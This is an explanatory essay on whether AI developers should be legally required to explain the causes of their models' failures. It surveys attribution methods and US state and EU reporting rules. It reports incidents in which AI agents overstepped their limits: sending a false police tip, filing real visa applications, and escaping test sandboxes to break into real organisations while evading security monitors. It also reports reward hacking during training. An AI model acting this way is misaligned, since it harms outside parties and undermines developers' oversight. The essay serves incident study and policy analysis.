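# Should AI developers be legally required to explain what caused their models' failures?

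## AI incidents and the question of cause

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour causes harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Developers sometimes publish accounts of these events, and governments have begun to require some reporting of them. Developers seldom establish in these accounts what in the system produced the behaviour, and lawmakers are left to decide whether to require that as well.

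On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The tip was false, and police later found it in the site's records, marked as spam, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Part of this incident is easy to explain. The model encountered the form because Anthropic had set it to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. It is harder to explain why the model then filled in the form and sent it. In an October 9 report on this and other unintended actions, Anthropic described most of them as "persistence", meaning working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task cannot be completed as given. The term only names a pattern, and a fuller explanation would identify what in the model's training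 made that pattern likely, and perhaps what computation inside the model produced it on that occasion, with evidence for both.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability for every token that might come next. It calculates these probabilities by representing the text as numbers, then multiplying and combining them with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A program picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the function again, building the answer one token at a time.

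Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights, which start out random. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the function predicts each token in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. The training program scores each prediction with a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the function gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. The program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes all those changes together, and moves on to the next batch of text. After trillions of tokens, the function can continue almost any kind of text, including working computer code.

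A pretrained model does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in a training environment, which consists of a task, the tools for it and a procedure for scoring the result. This score is the reward, and the training program adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded kinds of output more probable. Developers therefore choose what is rewarded, but they may not foresee how that choice will affect the model's behaviour. For example, training strengthens a shortcut if it receives as much reward as doing the task as intended.

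This is usually called reward hacking, which means scoring well in training or testing by means the designers did not intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case from February 2026, when the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, a model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that did not mention a reviewer. The habit had spread from environments that did. The model had also learned to collect a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training and went back to an earlier copy of the weights. In April it froze changes to its training environments for roughly a month, and during the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix for faults ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. A developer can therefore know roughly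 how many defects its training contains without knowing which of them, if any, caused a particular failure months later.

### How a model runs

After training, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer changes the model. Its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, change with the input. A request for a recipe and a request for a cyberattack use the same weights but produce different activations. Researchers with access to the model can record these numbers, but the numbers are unlabeled. Interpretability is the research field that tries to work out what they represent.

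Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also act, because software around the model gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line. When the model writes a request in a set format, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Most current models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. The transcript of a run records all inputs, outputs, tool use and written reasoning, and can be very long. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The company's investigators relied mainly on reading the chain of thought, but cautioned that models do not always include everything relevant in it.

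A model can behave differently in two runs of the same task because it chooses each token partly at random. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos 5, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An explanation of that failure has to account for the model's tendency to exceed the scope in some runs. A few reruns without the failure prove little, because at a failure rate of 9 in 43, five runs in a row would avoid it about 31% of the time.

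Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from other systems and often from the internet. In the four incidents described in Anthropic's September assessment, the prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Developers also add safeguards, most commonly classifiers, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs in real time and block prohibited material, such as instructions for writing malware. A developer can switch them off without changing the model's weights, and Anthropic does so for testers who need to measure what a model can do. After the summer's incidents, the company also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A missing classifier explains why nothing stopped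 an action, but not why the model attempted it.

### Why ordinary debugging does not carry over

When conventional software fails, an engineer can often reproduce the fault, step through the program until the wrong result appears, and identify the line responsible. Changing that line and running the program again confirms the diagnosis. Parts of an AI incident can be diagnosed in the same way. The open internet connection, for example, was a setting, which people can find and correct.

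The model's behaviour is harder to explain because neither its code nor its weights contain a written instruction such as "submit the form" for Claude to follow. Each weight contributes to many different outputs, and any one behaviour depends on many weights acting together on a particular input. An investigator with a complete copy of the weights could reproduce a failure repeatedly and still not understand it. Investigators have to infer the cause from transcripts, reruns with one detail of the situation changed, comparisons between versions of the model, or the model's activations.

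Such inferences can be wrong. Anthropic first disclosed three of its four incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. At the time it regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to have attacked real targets in the belief that they were part of a simulation. The models had repeatedly said so in their chains of thought. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its investigators had rerun Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript, editing the text to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards the convenient belief, and conceded that it should not have relied on the model's own words to make such strong claims about what the model believed.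 It also searched its training for a root cause, meaning a cause whose removal would have prevented this failure and others like it, but could not identify a single one.

Six weeks separate the two accounts. A law that demanded an explanation within a month of disclosure would have obtained the first.

### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The definition of an incident determines which events anyone might have to explain, and the definitions in use differ. Several later frameworks build on one from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Its paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the "development, use or malfunction" of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. The harm may be to people's health (including mental health),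 to the running of critical infrastructure, to human rights and other legally protected rights, or to property (including money), communities or the environment.

In the same scheme, an AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". Hazards include near misses and elements of a system's design, training and operating context, so a training environment that rewards cheating could count as a hazard before any model trained in it has caused damage.

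Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define these terms differently. They count near misses as incidents and use "hazard" only for a condition of the system, which becomes a "situation" once the system meets an outside environment. In the Philadelphia case, the hazard would be a model's tendency to push past obstacles, and the situation would be putting that model on the live web. The tip in the spam folder was a near miss, but it would have been a harm event if detectives had spent a week on it.

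In October 2026, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits set by its operator. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside, though such harm affects the incident's severity. It excludes actions induced by an attacker, for example by planting hostile instructions in a web page, because those count as instructed. A "control near miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

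The choice of definition affects which failures developers would have to explain. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and in May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications there. The department processed none of them. Without harm, this is at most a hazard under the OECD's definition, but Hoefer thinks it looks a lot like a control incident under the agencies' definition. A duty to explain only harmful events would probably miss this behaviour, although an investigator would want to understand it before it hurt someone.

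*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) lists whether a recurring failure is one incident or many among the unsettled questions. Anthropic's four incidents covered seven runs, because the company counted four runs in which one model attacked the same target as a single incident. Grouping runs by cause would be more useful for prevention than grouping them by target, but it is harder, because someone must first find the cause.

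### Notification, report, investigation

People use "incident reporting" for several activities that differ in speed and in what they require. A notification tells an authority or an affected party that something has happened. It needs to be quick, and it can be useful without mentioning causes. A report is a written account of the event. An investigation involves gathering evidence and testing explanations against it, and it may continue long after the first report.

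Anthropic detected the Philadelphia tip in late September, according to Hoefer. CBS News reported in *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* that the company notified the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent the tip, and said a report would follow that Friday. That report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), sorted the behaviours it covered into four categories. It omitted the names of the organisations involved and some detail, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

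Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts to find its cybersecurity incidents, but later discovered that the search had missed some relevant transcripts, including those of a fourth incident. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of these for a Claude model to review. Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, for a separate investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

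Investigators can't establish what caused a failure unless somebody has kept the evidence. Sidhu and colleagues propose that organisations keep records of how people used the system, what an agent did and how its permissions changed, as well as design changes, safeguards and approvals. Their list concerns systems already in use. An investigator looking for a cause in training would also need records of the training data, environments and rewards, which the developer holds.

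### The question in its parts

Whether the law should require developers to explain their models' failures depends first on whether anyone can find the causes. Anthropic had the weights, the training records and the staff, and still found no single root cause for the behaviour that worried it most. Since developers cannot explain a cause that nobody has found, a law could instead require them to look for one and report honestly how far they got.

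Another question is who should investigate the cause. The developer has the best access but also the most to lose from an unwelcome answer. An outsider such as METR is freer to reach such an answer, but under an agreement like the one Anthropic signed, it has only the access the company grants.

Who may read the findings is equally contentious. A candid account of what failed and what engineers knew at the time helps others prevent a repetition, but Hoefer points out that it could help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries and note that systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because people who fear a fine are slower to volunteer what they know.

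*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, October 9, 2026) reported that the US administration was taking a more active stance after Anthropic's disclosures about government systems. The White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. A developer could meet both requirements without learning why its model acted as it did.

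## What makes an incident report mechanistic

An explanation of an AI incident can stop at any of four levels, and readers can do different things with each. In an invented example, a retailer asks an AI agent to reset the test copy of its stock database overnight. The reset fails because the agent's account lacks permission. The agent then finds an administrator's password in a settings file, logs in with it, and deletes the live database instead of the test copy.

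### Four levels of explanation

The sequence of events is what happened, in order, as in the paragraph above. The retailer can use it to work out what to restore and whom to inform. It supports few predictions, except that the same steps would do the same damage again.

The operating conditions are the prompts, tools, safeguards, infrastructure and staff decisions around the model when it failed. Here they include the password in a readable file and the lack of a requirement that a person approve deletions. The retailer can fix both within a day, and other companies using the same agent can check for them. Someone who knows only these conditions can't predict what the agent will do when it meets a different obstacle, such as a spending limit.

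The training cause is the data, reward or training stage that made the model disposed to behave as it did. Perhaps the developer trained the model on thousands of administration tasks that rewarded it for finishing, whatever credentials it used. Readers could expect similar behaviour when the model meets other obstacles, and in other models trained on the same tasks. Correcting the tasks and retraining the model protects every customer, though it costs far more than deleting a file.

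The internal mechanism is the computation inside the model that produced the behaviour. Researchers might find a pattern of activations that appears when a task is blocked and makes the model more likely to try somebody else's credentials. They could use the pattern to predict where else the model would do this, build a monitor for it, or try to suppress it. They would still not know which part of the training produced the pattern.

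In a mechanistic incident report, the developer identifies a cause in the model's training or a mechanism inside the model, and gives evidence for it. A thorough account of only the events and operating conditions isn't mechanistic, though it may be more useful on the day of the incident.

### Causes, contributing factors and stated reasons

Annex 13, the international standard for air accident investigation, defines causes as actions, omissions, events or conditions that "led to" an accident, and contributing factors as those whose absence would have made the accident less probable or its consequences less severe. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the international pilots' federation, quotes both definitions and argues that investigators should write only of contributing factors, because the word "cause" over-simplifies.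 ICCAIA, which represents aerospace manufacturers, has warned that courts may take the word to imply culprits. A working paper from ICAO, the UN aviation agency, defines a cause more exactly, as something whose removal would have prevented the occurrence or reduced the injuries or damage.

Removing one factor often makes a language model's failure rarer without ruling it out, because the model picks its tokens partly at random. If deletions become rarer without the password, the password is a contributing factor, but investigators can usually give only a probability that it caused this particular deletion.

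A justification also differs from a causal explanation. The retailer may have told the agent to finish before the shop opened, and a sympathetic reader might excuse some haste for that reason. But the deadline is a cause only if the agent would have behaved differently without it.

The agent may also have written in its chain of thought that the password was there for its use. This is evidence, but the same model produced both the sentence and the deletion, and the sentence may not reflect the computation behind the deletion. Investigators can treat it as a hypothesis and test it by editing the settings file so that the password plainly belongs to someone else, then rerunning the agent to see whether the deletions stop.

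### The counterfactual test

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished transcript isn't enough to establish a cause, because the reader can't distinguish what caused the failure from what merely accompanied it. They propose that investigators restore the system to an earlier moment, change one thing, and let the agent continue.

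Suppose investigators do this for the retailer (the numbers are again invented). They run the agent 100 times from the point just before the reset failed, and it deletes the live database in 40 runs. They then remove the password, change nothing else, and run the agent another 100 times. It deletes the database in 10 of those runs, having found another way in.

The probability of necessity is the chance that a failure would not have happened without a factor, given that both the factor and the failure did occur. This definition comes from Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*. Under two assumptions, it equals the failure rate with the factor, minus the rate without it, divided by the rate with it:

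(0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75

The password was therefore necessary in about 75% of the failures, since 10 of the 40 runs would have failed anyway.

One assumption is exogeneity, meaning that the factor's presence is unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. It often fails in ordinary usage logs, since customers who leave passwords in files may also write vaguer instructions. In a rerun, the investigators decide whether the password is there, so the assumption holds as long as they restore everything else correctly.

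Restoring a run exactly from a snapshot can be harder than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested their own snapshot software on 24 saved states, using a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same snapshot matched each other in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when the simulated tools failed rarely and in 20 when they failed more often. The snapshot had omitted the position of the random-number generator, and saving it removed every difference. Comparing copies only with each other can therefore miss such errors. The final scores were the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show that these errors lead to wrong conclusions.

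The formula also assumes monotonicity, meaning that removing the password never causes a deletion that would not otherwise have happened. This might be false, because without the password the agent might search more widely and find a more dangerous route. The 10 failures without the password might then all occur in cases other than the original 40, which would mean the password was necessary for all 40. Without monotonicity, the true figure could be anywhere from 75% to 100%.

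Chance also makes the 75% uncertain. With 100 runs in each condition, its standard 95% confidence interval is roughly 53% to 87%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for legal responsibility, because it puts the probability of necessity at 50% or more. The password quadrupled the risk, but with half as many runs the interval would have extended below 50%.

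A company deciding whether to leave passwords in files would want a different number, the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a run that went well without the password would have failed with it. Under the same assumptions, this is 0.30 / 0.90, so adding the password would have made only about 33% of those runs fail, even though it was necessary in most of the failures.

Tian and Pearl also caution that these quantities assume stable hidden conditions, which intrinsically random systems lack. Investigators can repeat a model's random draws, but removing the password changes the text, so the same draws may pick different tokens. The 75% is therefore best read as a fact about the reruns and only an estimate for the single run that wiped the database.

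The test can also help find the step where a run went wrong. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a message containing hostile instructions, decides to grant a refund, and then issues it. The last step only carries out the earlier decision. Shah's program reruns the agent from each step, but rerunning an early step also gives every later step another chance to go differently, so even irrelevant early steps appear to matter. The program therefore selects the latest step where a rerun still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar et al., 2026) uses a looser test, which counts a step as a cause of the failure if any of several suggested corrections to it makes the run succeed. This test might pick out a step where the agent did nothing wrong, because a clever correction there could still make the run succeed.

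Either method can show when the agent became committed to the failure, but not what made it likely to. To find the cause, investigators have to change something in the model or its training. They might compare versions trained with and without certain tasks, or use activation patching, which replaces some of the model's activations with those from a run that didn't fail.

### What investigators need

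Investigators can only test factors that they have thought of and have records for. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, address both needs with a framework adapted from the study of human error in fields such as aviation. It has three classes of factors:

- System factors come from how the developer built the agent. They include training and feedback data, learning methods, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding, which is the software connecting the model to its user and tools.
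- Contextual factors belong to the particular use, such as a vague task, a faulty tool or a web page with hostile instructions.
- Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task. It may overlook an input, misread what it means, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly.

These classes don't match the four levels of explanation. A system factor may be a training cause, such as bad feedback data, or an operating condition, such as a badly written system prompt. Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors by observable behaviour and do not assume human-like cognition behind them. Writing that an agent "misunderstood" its task therefore describes the failure more precisely but doesn't explain what in the model produced it.

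Ezell and colleagues analyzed EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract private data by sending an email with hidden instructions. They could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish those instructions from its user's requests, or had distinguished them and complied anyway. The two errors would probably need different fixes.

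To settle such questions, they want investigators to have activity logs covering the model's inputs, written reasoning and actions, and the surrounding software's inputs and outputs. Investigators would also need documentation of the training, a log of changes to each version, and details of the tools, including any errors and the tools' state before and after use. Since much of this is confidential, the incident report would contain only the exact model version, basic facts about the tools, non-sensitive settings and a redacted log. Developers would keep the rest and share it with investigators on request. In severe cases, developers would also give investigators access to the model to reconstruct the incident.

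Short retention periods could defeat this plan. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered to store nothing for some customers. Anthropic took more than two months to detect the false tip to the Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent had sent it, the transcript might have been deleted by then.

### Fault trees and "the root cause"

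Engineers often organise multiple causes with fault-tree analysis. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes how analysts start from an undesired event and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could produce it. They connect the faults with AND gates, where every input must occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. In the retailer's case, the database is deleted only if the agent attempts the deletion, has sufficient permission, and doesn't need anyone's approval. It can get the permission from the password or from some other opening.

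A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of faults that is enough to cause the event. This tree has two, which differ only in where the permission comes from. Removing the password blocks only one of them, which is why 10 runs in 100 still failed. Requiring a person's approval would block both.

The handbook recommends fault trees for diagnosing failures as well as preventing them, but notes that a tree includes only the faults its analysts consider realistic. Fault trees are also limited for AI incidents because "the agent attempts the deletion" is a single event at the bottom of the tree, and a mechanistic report would have to explain that event.

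Fault trees also show why the phrase "the root cause" can be misleading. When several faults were each necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the failure. Shah points out that if two steps cause a failure only jointly, each looks fully responsible while the other stays in place, so their effects add up to about 200%. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide the responsibility by averaging the difference each factor makes over every order in which the factors could be added. If two factors are harmful only together, whichever is added second makes all the difference, so each receives half the responsibility. In a simulation with a known answer, Shah's program assigned the two steps 0.44 and 0.45, which together are close to the correct total of 0.91.

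Such shares are more useful for dividing blame than for preventing failures, because removing a cause with only a half share may still prevent every recurrence.

What counts as a root cause also depends on which other failures we want to prevent by removing it. A leftover password is a root cause if we want to stop agents from misusing leftover passwords. But removing one password does little to stop agents from working around a refusal of permission, and the cause of that probably lies in training. Anthropic called a configuration error the "proximate cause" of its four break-ins and believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them. It also looked for causes in training, because it wanted its models to behave properly even when such protections fail. A law that required developers to explain "the root cause" without specifying the kind of failure to prevent would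 leave that choice to them.

### Hard cases

Some failures have causes outside the model. Suppose a server fault scrambles the probabilities that a medical chatbot calculates, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose. When the developer reruns the same input through the same weights on working servers, the error never appears. The server fault explains the failure, so a report can be complete without being mechanistic. If the law required a mechanistic explanation for every incident, the developer would have a reason to invent one. It would be better for the law to accept evidence, such as these reruns, that the model was not at fault.

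Deciding what to report is harder when two models cause the same harm for different reasons. Both might break into a company's computers, one after mistaking the company for part of a simulation and the other after correctly identifying it as real. The sequence of events could be identical, but clearer evidence that the company is real should stop only the model that was mistaken.

Two of Anthropic's incidents come close to this. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, while Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic reran Opus 4.7 from points in its transcript, the model acted against the target in about 69% of runs. Adding a registration record that showed an established business barely changed the rate (about 67%), but adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to about 23%, so the model's behaviour apparently depended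 on permission.

Mythos 5 did not behave as its stated belief would predict. It wrote that its surroundings might be real in about 11% of reruns, and in about 88% when it received extra evidence of this just before committing to its plan. It acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of reruns with or without the extra evidence. Unambiguous evidence stopped the original plan, so the belief may have played some part. A developer should list a belief as a cause only to the extent that changing it changes the action. These percentages come from reruns that started midway through a transcript, and they might differ in fresh runs.

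Those experiments changed the text given to the models, so they tested operating conditions. A report can also be mechanistic without identifying the internal mechanism if the developer tests a training cause. Anthropic partly did this when it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and trained it with more tasks that teach a model to respect boundaries. In simulated scenarios scored from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. This is evidence that the lack of such tasks contributed to the tendency, but not that it caused the break-in. It also doesn't show whether the extra training removed the tendency or only made it less visible in tests. Investigators might be able to determine that by finding the internal mechanism.

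## What the law now requires developers to report

No US law written for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, requires them to explain what in a model or its training caused a failure. The EU comes closest with its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign it promise to analyze the root cause of a serious incident, but they could arguably keep that promise by discussing only prompts and safeguards.

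These rules are new. In July 2025, according to Wei and Heim, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California followed that September, and New York and Illinois have since copied much of its law.

### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and has further duties. All three laws require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the Californian statute, lists four kinds:

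- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

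A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

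Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without harm, so developers don't have to report most near misses. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, records that legislators narrowed some categories to events that actually result in harm to address opponents' concerns. They also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

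The laws differ more in their deadlines, as shown in the bill texts behind the other two laws, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that it occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
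| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

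The report can be very short. On the states' reporting forms, developers must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. Suppose the agent that deleted the retailer's database had deleted a hospital's instead, and a patient had died. The developer could comply by writing that the agent found a password, logged in and deleted the records. This account would cover the sequence of events, the first of the four levels of explanation. The question about internal use relates to the operating conditions, but no question covers the password, the missing approval step or the training.

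A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, so if it traced the deletion three months later to a set of training tasks, it would not have to tell the state. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that these laws also don't specify what investigation should follow a report or what evidence developers must keep.

New York could start requiring developers to report causes without passing another law. Its new office can make rules, and the current law expressly lets the office consider requiring information after a critical safety incident.

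A developer's own promises can also create a legal duty to investigate what caused a failure. Large frontier developers must publish and comply with a safety framework that covers, among other things, how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. A company that included causal investigations in its framework would therefore be legally required to carry them out, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

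From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must explain any material departure from the law's requirements on frameworks and transparency, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes. The auditor would be explaining the company's conduct rather than the cause of a model's failure, but could check whether the company had carried out an investigation that its framework promised.

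All three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that honestly reported the wrong cause would probably not be breaking them. This matters for any future duty to explain, because a developer's first account may be wrong. Anthropic had to withdraw its first account of its models' break-ins after six weeks.

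### The Hugging Face breach under the state definition

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the states' shared definition to this breach and concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it. They discuss all three laws, but only California's was in force at the time.

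The first three kinds of incident don't apply, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining kind, deception of the developer, applies only if all of its elements are present.

The agents may have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since they bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen answers. Arnold and Llerena also consider a more innocent explanation, that the agents simply used every available means of solving the task. When the two wrote, public accounts did not establish whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which makes deception more plausible.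 Only the evasion at OpenAI would count, because the definition concerns the developer's own controls and monitoring.

The breach must also fall outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking, but only on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena could tell, it was not designed to elicit an attack on a real company, so they consider this requirement arguably met.

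They find it hardest to show that the breach "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". It caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI models, and a definition that counted them all would have no limit.

The definition of catastrophic risk does, however, mention unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. The breach fell short of the definition's scale, so a regulator would have to argue that it showed an increased chance of similar conduct causing more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

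That argument depends partly on why the agents behaved as they did. The behaviour would probably recur in more dangerous settings if training had taught them to break out whenever a tool failed, but it might not if they were reacting to an oddity of one test. A developer could therefore need to know part of the cause before it could tell whether the incident was reportable. Arnold and Llerena object that the definition requires in advance the information that reports are supposed to produce.

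The breach also shows why the start of the reporting period matters. According to The Next Web, an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. California's 15 days start when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident, and staff who misjudge an alert can say they haven't discovered one. Under the New York and Illinois wording, the 72 hours can begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, even if nobody has reached that conclusion.

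Anthropic's smaller incidents fit the definition even less well. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the 20 incomplete visa applications injured nobody and were far from catastrophic. If legislators required developers to explain only the incidents that meet the existing definition, the requirement would not cover most of the failures developers have recently disclosed.

State officials have instead used their general legal powers. Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and some weeks later Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A subpoena can cover training records and internal messages that are not listed on the states' forms. OpenAI has since acknowledged in a technical report that training sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. This is evidence that training was a cause, and OpenAI would not have had to include it in a critical safety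 incident report.

### Serious incidents in the EU

The EU's AI Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires providers of these models to track and document serious incidents, and to report "relevant information" about them and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

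Under the Act, an incident is serious if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is much broader than the American one, because serious harm to one person's property can be enough. Both definitions mostly leave out near misses.

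Article 55 does not set a reporting deadline in days or mention causes, but the Code of Practice covers both. Signing the Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act, while other providers must do so another way. OpenAI has signed the whole Code, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes.

Commitment 9 of the Code's safety and security chapter covers serious incidents. Its deadlines for a first report run from the day a signatory becomes aware that its model was involved:

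- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

The first report must give the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, and the response. The root cause analysis can come later. While the incident is unresolved, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If Anthropic's break-ins had counted as resolved on the day the company disclosed them, its corrected explanation would have come before the final report was due.

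In the root cause analysis, signatories must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to the model generating them. The Code's examples of such factors are the inputs and any failure or circumvention of safeguards, which are all operating conditions. The cause in training and the mechanism inside the model would also be contributing factors in the ordinary sense, but neither is mentioned in the Code. A signatory that reported only a malicious prompt and a classifier that missed it could plausibly claim to have complied.

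Signatories have to provide everything on the Code's list only as far as they know it, at a level of detail that suits the severity of the incident, and must record what they don't yet have. They promise to investigate causes, but they can apparently report that the cause is unknown if that is true. The weakness is that the Code gives the AI Office no standard for deciding whether a developer has investigated thoroughly enough.

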